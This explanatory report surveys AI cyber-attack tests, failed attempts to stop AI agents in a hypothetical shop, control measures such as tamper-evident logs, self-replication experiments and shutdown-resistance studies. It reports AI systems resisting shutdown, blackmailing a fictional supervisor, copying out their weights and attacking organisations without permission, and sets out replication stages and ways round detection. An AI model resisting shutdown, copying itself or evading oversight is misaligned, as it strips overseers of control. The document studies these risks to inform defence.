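| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would do the same about 5% of the time. But at $168 a run, an attacker can afford some failures. Unlike on its earlier ranges, AISI also saw models form hypotheses about the services they were attacking, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools.

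Some features of the test made the attack easier than AISI intended. A setup error in a router let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked poorly on simulated hardware. The machines' patches also dated from before September. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against hacking too, so ordinary users would not get the same results. Real company networks differ in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. Most rely on cloud services, and many contain old systems that Zero Energy lacked.

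The most important limit is that no person or AI investigated or responded to alerts during the attack, although protective software ran automatically. A good security team would have had most of a day to notice a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run and cut it off. This is less reassuring when an AI already monitors the network and responds to alerts, because nobody is then defending against that AI's own actions unless the company has kept a separate defender.

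Other tests produced similar but less dramatic results. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226, or 38%, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed the other 140. OpenAI calls a model's cyber ability "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI believes both Astra models meet this threshold, and AISI said its results support that view.

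The models AISI tested were following instructions, so their ability to break in doesn't mean that a model will do so unprompted. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. That is useful in an agent that holds real permissions, but it only describes how the model tends to behave, and an operator who relies on it is no longer relying on technical barriers to access.

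### A stop order, system by system

Imagine an online shop whose AI agents administer its cloud accounts, where they create servers, issue credentials, install patches and handle alerts. The shop rents its servers from one company and access to an AI model from another. One night its spending shoots up, and the finance director orders the agents stopped. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a real case of such spending. Assume that the shop's agents have no interest in keeping themselves running and are doing their jobs more or less as the shop asked.

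The order first has to reach the engineer on duty. It goes into the shop's alert system, where the agents sort messages by urgency and place it below a hundred security warnings. After an hour the director gives up waiting and phones her.

The engineer tries the emergency administrator account, but the agents deleted it in the spring because good security practice is to remove powerful accounts that nobody uses. She finds a colleague whose administrator account still works.

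Together they cancel the agents' credentials, using an inventory that the agents maintain. The inventory does not yet include two keys from earlier that evening. Some of the cancelled credentials had also been used to create temporary passes, which other systems will accept until the passes expire.

Next they set the management software to run zero copies of the agents' program. The agents stop but restart a few minutes later, because a separate repair program compares the shop's systems with a master configuration file and corrects any difference. The agents maintain that file, and it still specifies twelve copies. While the engineers edit the file, the attack-response system detects an unusual account cancelling credentials in bulk and locks the colleague out.

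The engineers have now corrected the file, and the dashboard shows no agent activity. But the agents also ran the program that collects the logs, so the dashboard would look the same if two of them were still working. In the morning, staff restore the damaged parts of the website from a backup that contains the agents' program and a valid key.

The shop can still get help from outside. The company that supplies the model can refuse requests from the shop's account, and the cloud company can suspend all the shop's servers, though that would also close the shop. The agents can't overrule either decision. But both suppliers will want proof that the caller speaks for the shop, and will check the caller's details against the contacts on file. If the agents administer those records too, this check may take a while.

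### Keeping some controls out of the AI's hands

Engineers know how to prevent each of these failures, and most of the methods are older than AI. One is what accountants call separation of duties, which means that the employee who approves a payment should not be the one who makes it. In the shop, the agents that install patches could not issue credentials, and the agents that respond to attacks could not lock a short list of human accounts. OpenAI's emergency procedure divides the work in a similar way, with software raising the alarm and staff deciding whether to pause. Dividing the jobs between two copies of one model protects less than it appears to, because both may make the same mistake. Using different models, or people, costs more and slows the work. When one team finds a flaw and another has to approve the repair, attackers have longer to exploit the flaw.

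People can also keep master credentials that no AI can cancel. For example, a company might store a physical security key in a safe and require two employees to use it together. Such a key would have let the shop's engineer in at once. But thieves would also want it, and it becomes useless if staff lose it or forget how it works, so the company has to practice using it. Security teams normally try to keep as few powerful permissions as possible. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic reduced standing access to the systems that hold its weights after its agents reached live systems. This leaves fewer accounts for a thief to steal, but it could also leave fewer people who can get in during an emergency, unless the company plans for one.

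A separate control channel lets people stop or inspect a computer without going through the software running on it. Examples include a power switch that staff operate from another network, a network cable they can pull, and controls built into the chips. In the shop, a power switch would have worked despite the locked account and the repair program. The company must buy and maintain the extra equipment and keep the AI from administering it. An attacker who took control of the channel could stop everything the company runs. A shop that rents its servers can't reach the switch, so it depends on the cloud company to operate the channel and respond when the shop calls.

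Protected logs help people see what happened. The simplest kind sends each entry straight to a machine that accepts new entries but won't change old ones. Engineers can add a mathematical check by giving each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint:

*fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n)*

Here H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint elsewhere will see the mismatch. This check can only prove that nobody rewrote the log afterwards, not that the entries were true or that the AI recorded everything. The company therefore also needs records from equipment outside the AI's control, such as network switches.

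Someone then has to read the logs, and their volume was one reason for using AI. Staff can check a random sample, which is good at finding repeated mistakes but poor at finding a single important one. If they re-examined 2% of the roughly 7,500 grades that the agent changed in the cloud study, they would review about 150. If the agent had got 50 of the 7,500 wrong, the sample would include at least one of those mistakes about 64% of the time. If only one grade was wrong, and it hid a real intrusion, the sample would miss it 98% of the time.

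Zero Energy had separate sets of accounts and a protected workstation for administrators, but the models still got past its defences. Unlike a key in a safe, a division that exists only in software is no stronger than that software, and it works best when someone is watching for attempts to cross it. Outsiders could test how well these arrangements hold up. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law that would require independent testing of powerful models for cyber and loss-of-control risks, and would require their developers to meet strong standards for protecting weights.

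Human control is easiest to keep over jobs that rarely need doing. A company creates a master credential or changes its emergency contacts only a few times a year, so giving that work to an AI saves very little time. Patching is a much harder case, because it gives power over nearly every program on a machine, but there are now thousands of flaws to patch. A company could require human approval only for patches that affect logins, logs or stop commands, and let the AI install the rest. But known flaws would then stay unpatched for longer in the programs that attackers most want to control.

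## How could an AI copy itself, and how far can current systems do it?

An operator can protect the controls on its own computers, but not on other people's. Copies of a model can reach other people's computers in three ways: the developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the AI copies itself. Nearly all the copies on other people's computers today are there because developers published the weights.

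### Copies that people make

To release an open-weight model, a developer posts its weights on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. The developer can take the page down later but can't recall the downloaded copies or learn how many people have passed them on. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If a developer shares the weights with only a few partners, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading. Even then, Barnett thinks it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

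Each running copy of an open-weight model still depends on a computer whose owner can turn it off. But no one can turn off every copy, and the developer can't add safeguards after release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that people can cheaply remove the refusals trained into these models. In late 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, an ability that only a few companies control today will be available to everyone within a year.

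Weights are also easy to move once a thief has access to them. According to Barnett, the top open models' weights take up about a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes), which fits on a portable drive. A thief could send that much data over a gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. A developer can slow the transfer by limiting how fast data leaves its machines. At a megabit per second, it would take about three months, although compressing the file would shorten that. The developer also has to guard more than one file, because a training run keeps many copies of the weights on different chips and saves earlier versions.

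### Why running a model takes so few chips

Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few can then run it. The chips are usually GPUs, processors that do many calculations at once. Training needs so many because the developer has to process an enormous amount of text, adjust the model's weights along the way, and finish within months.

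A common rule of thumb makes the difference clear. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Producing a token afterwards takes about two calculations per weight. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights, uses all of them for every token, and trains on 10 trillion tokens:

*training: 6 × 10¹² weights × 10¹³ tokens = 6 × 10²⁵ calculations*

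*producing one token: 2 × 10¹² calculations*

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 4,800 years to train this model, so training it in 100 days would take about 17,000 chips. One such chip could do the calculations for a new token in five thousandths of a second.

In practice, memory sets the minimum number of chips needed to run a model, because the weights have to be held in fast memory while it runs. The H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 H100s, or two typical servers.

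Smaller models need much less hardware. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran a model with a 119-gigabyte file on two H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. They ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a single older chip that cost $1 to $2 an hour. A model of that size can also run on a top gaming graphics card. A government could probably find every site able to train a leading model, because these sites are few and huge, but far more places can run a copy, including ordinary company server rooms.

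### The stages of self-replication

An AI that copies itself has to get through four stages.

| Stage | What the AI has to do | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copy the file out, or download a public one | A closed model's agents normally have no access to its weights |
| Obtain compute | Rent a machine with suitable chips, or break into one | Payment, identity checks and the small number of exposed machines with such chips |
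| Start a running copy | Transfer the file, install the software and get the model to answer | Failed transfers, missing software and too little memory |
| Keep it supplied and undisturbed | Pay the bills or stay unnoticed, and repair faults | Cloud companies, machine owners and security staff |

The first stage is a bigger obstacle for agents built on closed models than for those built on open-weight ones. An agent built on a closed model receives the model's answers over a network and has no access to the weights. It could copy its own program to another machine, but the new agent would still depend on the developer's servers, and the developer could cut it off. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, mainly tested open-weight models for this reason. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can copy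 the weights from its own machine or download them again.

An AI needs money and often proof of identity to obtain compute legally. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) points out that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is almost the same as acquiring resources. Some replication tests therefore check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. Breaking into a machine costs nothing, but few machines on the internet have suitable chips. Air and colleagues think that finding a suitable machine that is reachable and poorly defended is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside a laboratory.

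The third stage is mostly routine system administration, which current models do well. The last stage has no fixed end, because the copy has to keep running. A cloud company closes an account when the payments stop, and the owner of a hijacked server may notice that its expensive chips are always busy. Most replication tests end when the new copy answers a question, so they don't measure how long the copy would keep running.

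### Copying itself when told to

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether AI systems could copy themselves onto a computer they were already allowed to use. They built 32 systems, each combining a different model with the same agent program, and told each one to replicate itself but not how to do it. The target was a separate virtual machine with only basic software, so the system had to work out what was missing. They counted an attempt as a success only if the new model and its agent program were both running and answering requests.

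Eleven of the 32 systems tested copied themselves. The smallest of these had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% of attempts at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. Each system had only ten attempts, so the true rate behind a 70% score could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. In some attempts, systems did things nobody had asked for, such as ending other programs that got in their way.

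The result surprised people because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently judged that their models, which ranked higher on most public tests, posed little risk of self-replication. But the companies had tested separate skills, while the Fudan team tested the whole task with the hardest parts removed, so its systems did not have to break in, pay for anything or avoid a defender. The study is good evidence that modest models could already start a running copy of themselves in early 2025, but it does not show whether they could complete the other stages.

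### Completing the whole sequence

AISI's RepliBench covers more of the stages but tests them one at a time. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. AISI tracked models on 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to get copies running on new machines and to keep access to those machines.

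Scores on separate tasks can make the whole sequence look easier than it is. If a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only about 13% of the time. The tasks were also simplified. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate in the real world.

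In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models that showed abilities relevant to loss of control in laboratories "typically fail in basic ways or are detected", and that current systems could not combine those abilities over long periods in real environments. But its replication chart showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were both about a year old or more by then.

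Three months later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a Berkeley group that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test that combined several stages. They gave an agent the address of a server and told it to break in and install a complete working copy of a model and its agent program there. The server ran a web application with one simple security flaw. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

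| Model | Released | Attempts | Share that produced a running copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | – | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | – | 48 | 33% |

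The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times, but describing the task as a competition or a safety test could get around its refusals.

When the Claude models failed, it was usually after they had broken into the server. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in every attempt, but it transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy running in two. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the weights and then failed to get the copy to answer. Nearly all of the improvement from 6% to 81% therefore came from better system administration, a skill that developers have strong commercial reasons to keep improving. When the open-weight models failed late in the process, it was usually because the transfer timed out or the model ran out of room for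 the record of its own work.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have carried on.

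Such a chain was possible but far from reliable. In laboratory tests with the larger Qwen model, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. An agent with one try at each server would complete the chain in about one in a thousand runs. But a real agent could retry and attack several machines at once.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", as Landymore reported in *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. His group's experiment supports a narrower claim, that copying need not be hard once an AI has found a poorly secured machine with the right chips. The agents in the experiment didn't have to find their targets. The servers had suitable chips and no intrusion detection, and the application stored login details where real applications rarely do. Experts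 who spoke to Live Science thought it was too soon to panic, according to *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

An AI program can also spread to machines that can't run its model, if it uses computing power from machines that can. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another) around an open-weight model that fits on one GPU. The worm installed the model on the machines it took over that had a GPU. On other machines it installed only the agent program, which sent its requests to a GPU the worm had already captured.

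Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 computers and household devices. It spread to about 20 of them on average. By reading published warnings, it also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm worked out a new attack for each machine, whereas earlier worms came with a fixed list of flaws that defenders could repair to stop them. But the researchers had planted common weaknesses throughout the network, and they deliberately gave the worm no help in hiding.

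In October, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in its own simplified tests, which had some security steps removed, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Anthropic also forecast that small models might soon replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes, KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* reported. "A replicator like this would be challenging to shut down," the company said in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

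*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) argues that the threat is less new than it seems. Criminals have for years hijacked household devices without their owners' knowledge and controlled them together in networks called botnets. But an AI that devised its own attacks, as the worm did, would be harder to stop by fixing a list of known flaws.

These results make part of the February assessment outdated. Models can now carry out the stages in sequence, at least from a break-in to a running copy. It is still uncertain whether they could do this for long periods in real environments, because the researchers chose weak targets and ended the tests within hours or days.

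### Without instructions, and against defenders

In all the replication tests described so far, researchers instructed the AI to copy itself. An AI that copied itself without being told to would be a different kind of danger, and there is less evidence that AIs do this. In late 2025, AISI reported that it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its evaluations.

Other researchers have produced such attempts by creating situations that encourage them. In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down, and copied itself to another machine without being told to. Air and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of computers and put under pressure to keep a service running. They also cite an experiment in which researchers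 trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, then gave it opportunities to copy out its weights. It copied them out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Because these results vary so much with the set-up, they are weak evidence of a general drive to replicate, but they show that a model can start copying itself for reasons its developer did not intend.

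Agents have also attacked real organisations without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident METR investigated in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents that AISI was testing also attacked real organisations without permission that month, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Breaking in is only part of replicating, but it is the part Palisade had made artificially easy. The strongest models of late 2026 can also get through AISI's hardened test network, although nobody was responding to alerts there.

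A defender watching the network and servers would have a good chance of noticing a new copy, because more than a hundred gigabytes would arrive at a server and its chips might suddenly become busy. But Air and colleagues warn that companies working with AI routinely move files this large, and that the agents in the study used several transfer methods. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a 2024 industry report put the median time for companies to detect an intrusion at 10 days. An agent could make many copies in that time if it could find enough machines.

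An agent inside an AI company faces fewer obstacles, because the weights and the chips are already there. METR assessed this risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means and a motive for a small rogue deployment, in which they would keep running in secret. These agents would still be on the company's computers, so the company could stop them once it found out.

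### Could the copies support themselves?

A few stray copies could be a nuisance, but a large population would need a steady income. When METR began testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation", its definition required that an AI be able to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, 2023). Copies could spend what they earned on more copies, faster hardware or improving themselves. The definition does not require the AI to steal its own weights, since they may already be available.

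In November 2024, METR described how AI agents that copy themselves might form large populations outside human control, a threat it called rogue replication. It assumed that the agents could turn to crime instead of competing with legitimate businesses. For example, if they captured 5% of the money that criminals make by impersonating colleagues or suppliers in business emails, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also assumed that the agents could buy or rent ordinary GPU servers and spread them across many hidden sites. On these assumptions, it saw no decisive barrier to populations that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

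At the rental prices that Air and colleagues give, agents with $200 million a year could rent between 5,700 and 9,100 H100s continuously, enough for roughly 440 to 700 copies of a model with a terabyte of weights. The same money would pay for 11,000 to 23,000 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model. Each copy could answer requests from many agents at once, so there could be more agents than copies. Still, the largest populations would have to consist of small models, which would need to be skilled enough to earn the money.

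METR's weakest assumption is the agents' income. To earn it, the agents would have to take business from experienced human criminals while banks and police adapted to them. METR also claimed only that this might be possible, not that it was likely.

Since 2024, the technical obstacles to self-copying have fallen faster than the economic ones. Models that fit on one chip can now break into poorly secured servers and copy themselves, while in 2024 not even the best models had been shown to do this. No comparable experiment has yet shown copies earning enough to cover their costs for months while people tried to stop them.

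The largest developers have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic first treated replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists replication among the abilities to track as early signs of a loss of control.

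*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a scenario inspired by METR's threat model, describes rogue AIs emerging in mid-2026, after the release of a capable open-weight model. Their population grows to about 100,000 by November, and most of them work to earn money. November has passed, and there is no public evidence of a population near that size.

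## Do AI systems resist being turned off, and can they be built to accept it?

An AI that stopped whenever its operator asked would have one less reason to copy itself onto other people's computers. Staff would still have to notice a problem and get a message to the system, but it would not work against them. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether models accept being shut down by giving them a task and then announcing a shutdown. In the early tests, several leading models resisted most of the time. Resistance was much rarer in the 2026 tests, though no model in the largest one stopped every time.

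### Palisade's maths problems

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, which also tested whether models could break into servers and copy themselves. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a script that shut the model down. A model could fetch the next problem and let the script run, or it could interfere with the script. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

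OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the test, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade specified that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, the model still resisted in 67% of runs. Its resistance fell to 2% only when Palisade told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

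In February 2026, Palisade Research described a demonstration in which a language model controlled a robot. Again, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

Thorstad, who finds the test too narrow, adds that the task involved no serious harm and that, when the models were given an instruction about shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of 13. These points are fair, but few people will think to include such an instruction when they give an agent a job, and without one, three leading models resisted shutdown almost every time.

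### Blackmail in a fictional company

In a 2025 Anthropic test, a model read a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 pm. Models from several companies often threatened to expose the affair if the shutdown went ahead. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic had designed the scenario to corner the model, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone.

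Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test, according to The Next Web (2026). The result is weaker evidence for Haiku 4.5 than for its successors, because Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Anthropic didn't do this with later models, but the test was famous by then, and their training data may have included discussions of it.

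### Stop requests during ordinary work

Newer tests use more ordinary settings, partly because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven kinds of computing and office work. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In two of the seven kinds, the shortcut was to tamper with controls that would shut down a machine or a training run. Across all seven, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those runs. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, but telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

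The largest test of how models respond to stop requests is *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues took recordings of agents doing programming work, cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. Across 63,000 tests, the seven models postponed, refused or carried on working in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work.

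An AI that guards a network has trouble telling its owner from an intruder, and this study measured a version of that problem. In the main tests, each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the stop request came from its operator. The researchers also ran tests without signatures, and others with a fake stop request hidden in a file the agent read while working. The table gives results for the tasks on which models disobeyed most.

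| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

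Without signatures, most models either obeyed fake shutdown requests or ignored real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly all the real requests and most of the fakes, so anyone who could get it to read a file could halt it. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored almost all the fakes but also nearly a quarter of the real requests. When requests were signed, it stopped every time on these tasks. Much of what looks like disobedience is therefore doubt about who is asking, which developers can reduce by signing shutdown requests.

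Signatures did not eliminate disobedience. On the developers' recordings, 61% of the disobedient responses came after the model had run a signature check that confirmed the request was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as the reason for disobeying. After the budget warning, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the two sets of programming tasks, most disobedient models issued the next command without announcing a refusal, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

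The study leaves out some kinds of resistance. Biyani and colleagues blocked the models' commands, so they could see whether a model tried to carry on but not how far it would have gone. The study would also have scored an agent as perfectly obedient if it had talked its operator out of sending the request.

### Survival, unfinished work or unclear instructions?

A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival, wants to finish its task, or can't tell which of two conflicting instructions matters more. In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to separate these explanations. They ran a version of Palisade's experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1,000 times for each set of instructions, and counted the model as complying only if it fetched the next problem straight away.

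| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and here is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, with the shutdown coming after the task is done | 100% |

Gemini didn't always sabotage the script in the other 93% of runs. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes thought the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It wondered whether it was in 89% of the runs in which it disobeyed despite an advance warning.

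Gemini did not resist most when it was about to be wiped and replaced, and it did not resist after finishing its task. A model that valued survival for its own sake should have done both. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting, across 500 runs each.

Palisade's researchers disagree with this less than it seems, since their own paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. The two groups do differ over how easily instructions fix the problem. Palisade's clarified instructions left some resistance, and when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it worked less well than their own wording. Instructions are a weak safeguard if their success depends on the exact wording.

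One critic replied that the explanation missed the point. People have worried for years that an AI would avoid shutdown because shutdown gets in the way of its task, and these models did that. Explicit instructions outweighed that reasoning this time, the critic argued, but nobody can list in a prompt every harmful thing that might help with a task. One of the investigators answered that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model only pursues goals that people give it, they can also give it a rule that shutdown comes first. Such a rule might not override a goal that the model acquired in training and carried from one conversation to the next.

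The results of the blackmail test are harder to explain by unfinished work alone. In one version, Anthropic assigned the models no goal, and the emails said that the replacement had the same goals as the model it would replace. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and some expressed doubt about the emails' description of the replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

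Kutasov and colleagues later offered a less alarming explanation. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with very little about agents that use tools. In their account, when the model faced an unfamiliar scenario, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes a lot of science fiction about misbehaving machines. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

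The best-supported explanation for the results of Palisade's experiment is that the models had unfinished work and unclear instructions. There is little good evidence that current models value survival for its own sake, though the blackmail results are consistent with it. Either motive could make an agent hard to stop. Clearer instructions and signatures should help if the agent is trying to finish a task, but they might do nothing if it values survival itself.

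### An AI that defers because it is unsure

Some theorists would rather design an agent whose own goals give it a reason to accept shutdown than rely on instructions and training. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed doing this by making the agent uncertain about its objective, in a model called the off-switch game.

A robot is considering an action that would be worth *U* to a person. The robot wants what the person wants but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows *U*, lets it go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative. Acting is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values of *U*, weighted by how likely the robot thinks each one is. Switching off is worth 0. Waiting gives *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is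 worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

*E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)*

The robot therefore never loses by leaving the off switch in the person's hands, and it gains whenever it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20:

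*acting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4*

*deferring: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8*

Deferring is worth twice as much because the person blocks the plan in the bad case.

People make mistakes, however. Let *e* be the chance that the person decides wrongly, either stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one:

*deferring: 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e*

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. With a less reliable overseer, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. In practice, *e* would also have to include the chance that the person at the switch is an impostor.

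The robot's confidence matters just as much. If it were 99% sure that the plan was good, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect overseer would be worth 9.9, so it would defer only to someone who erred less than about 2% of the time. A system that knew far more than its overseers, or thought it did, would have little reason to defer to them. This is the main objection to the design, and it is most serious for the systems people would most want to be able to stop.

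Thorstad is more optimistic, arguing that an agent that cares about what people want should treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and become less sure of its plan. That seems right, but it assumes that the developer has already built such an agent. The scheme also needs overseers who can recognise a dangerous system and will act on what they see, as *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* points out.

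### Interruptions that teach the agent nothing

An agent that learns by trial and error could learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) places their work among methods for training agents that don't resist when people override their actions.

A hypothetical warehouse robot earns 10 points for each load it carries in from outside and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a worker switches it off and brings it in, so it earns nothing on half its outdoor trips. If the robot averages all its outdoor trips, including the interrupted ones, it estimates that outdoor work is worth 5 points a trip and learns to stay inside, which nobody intended.

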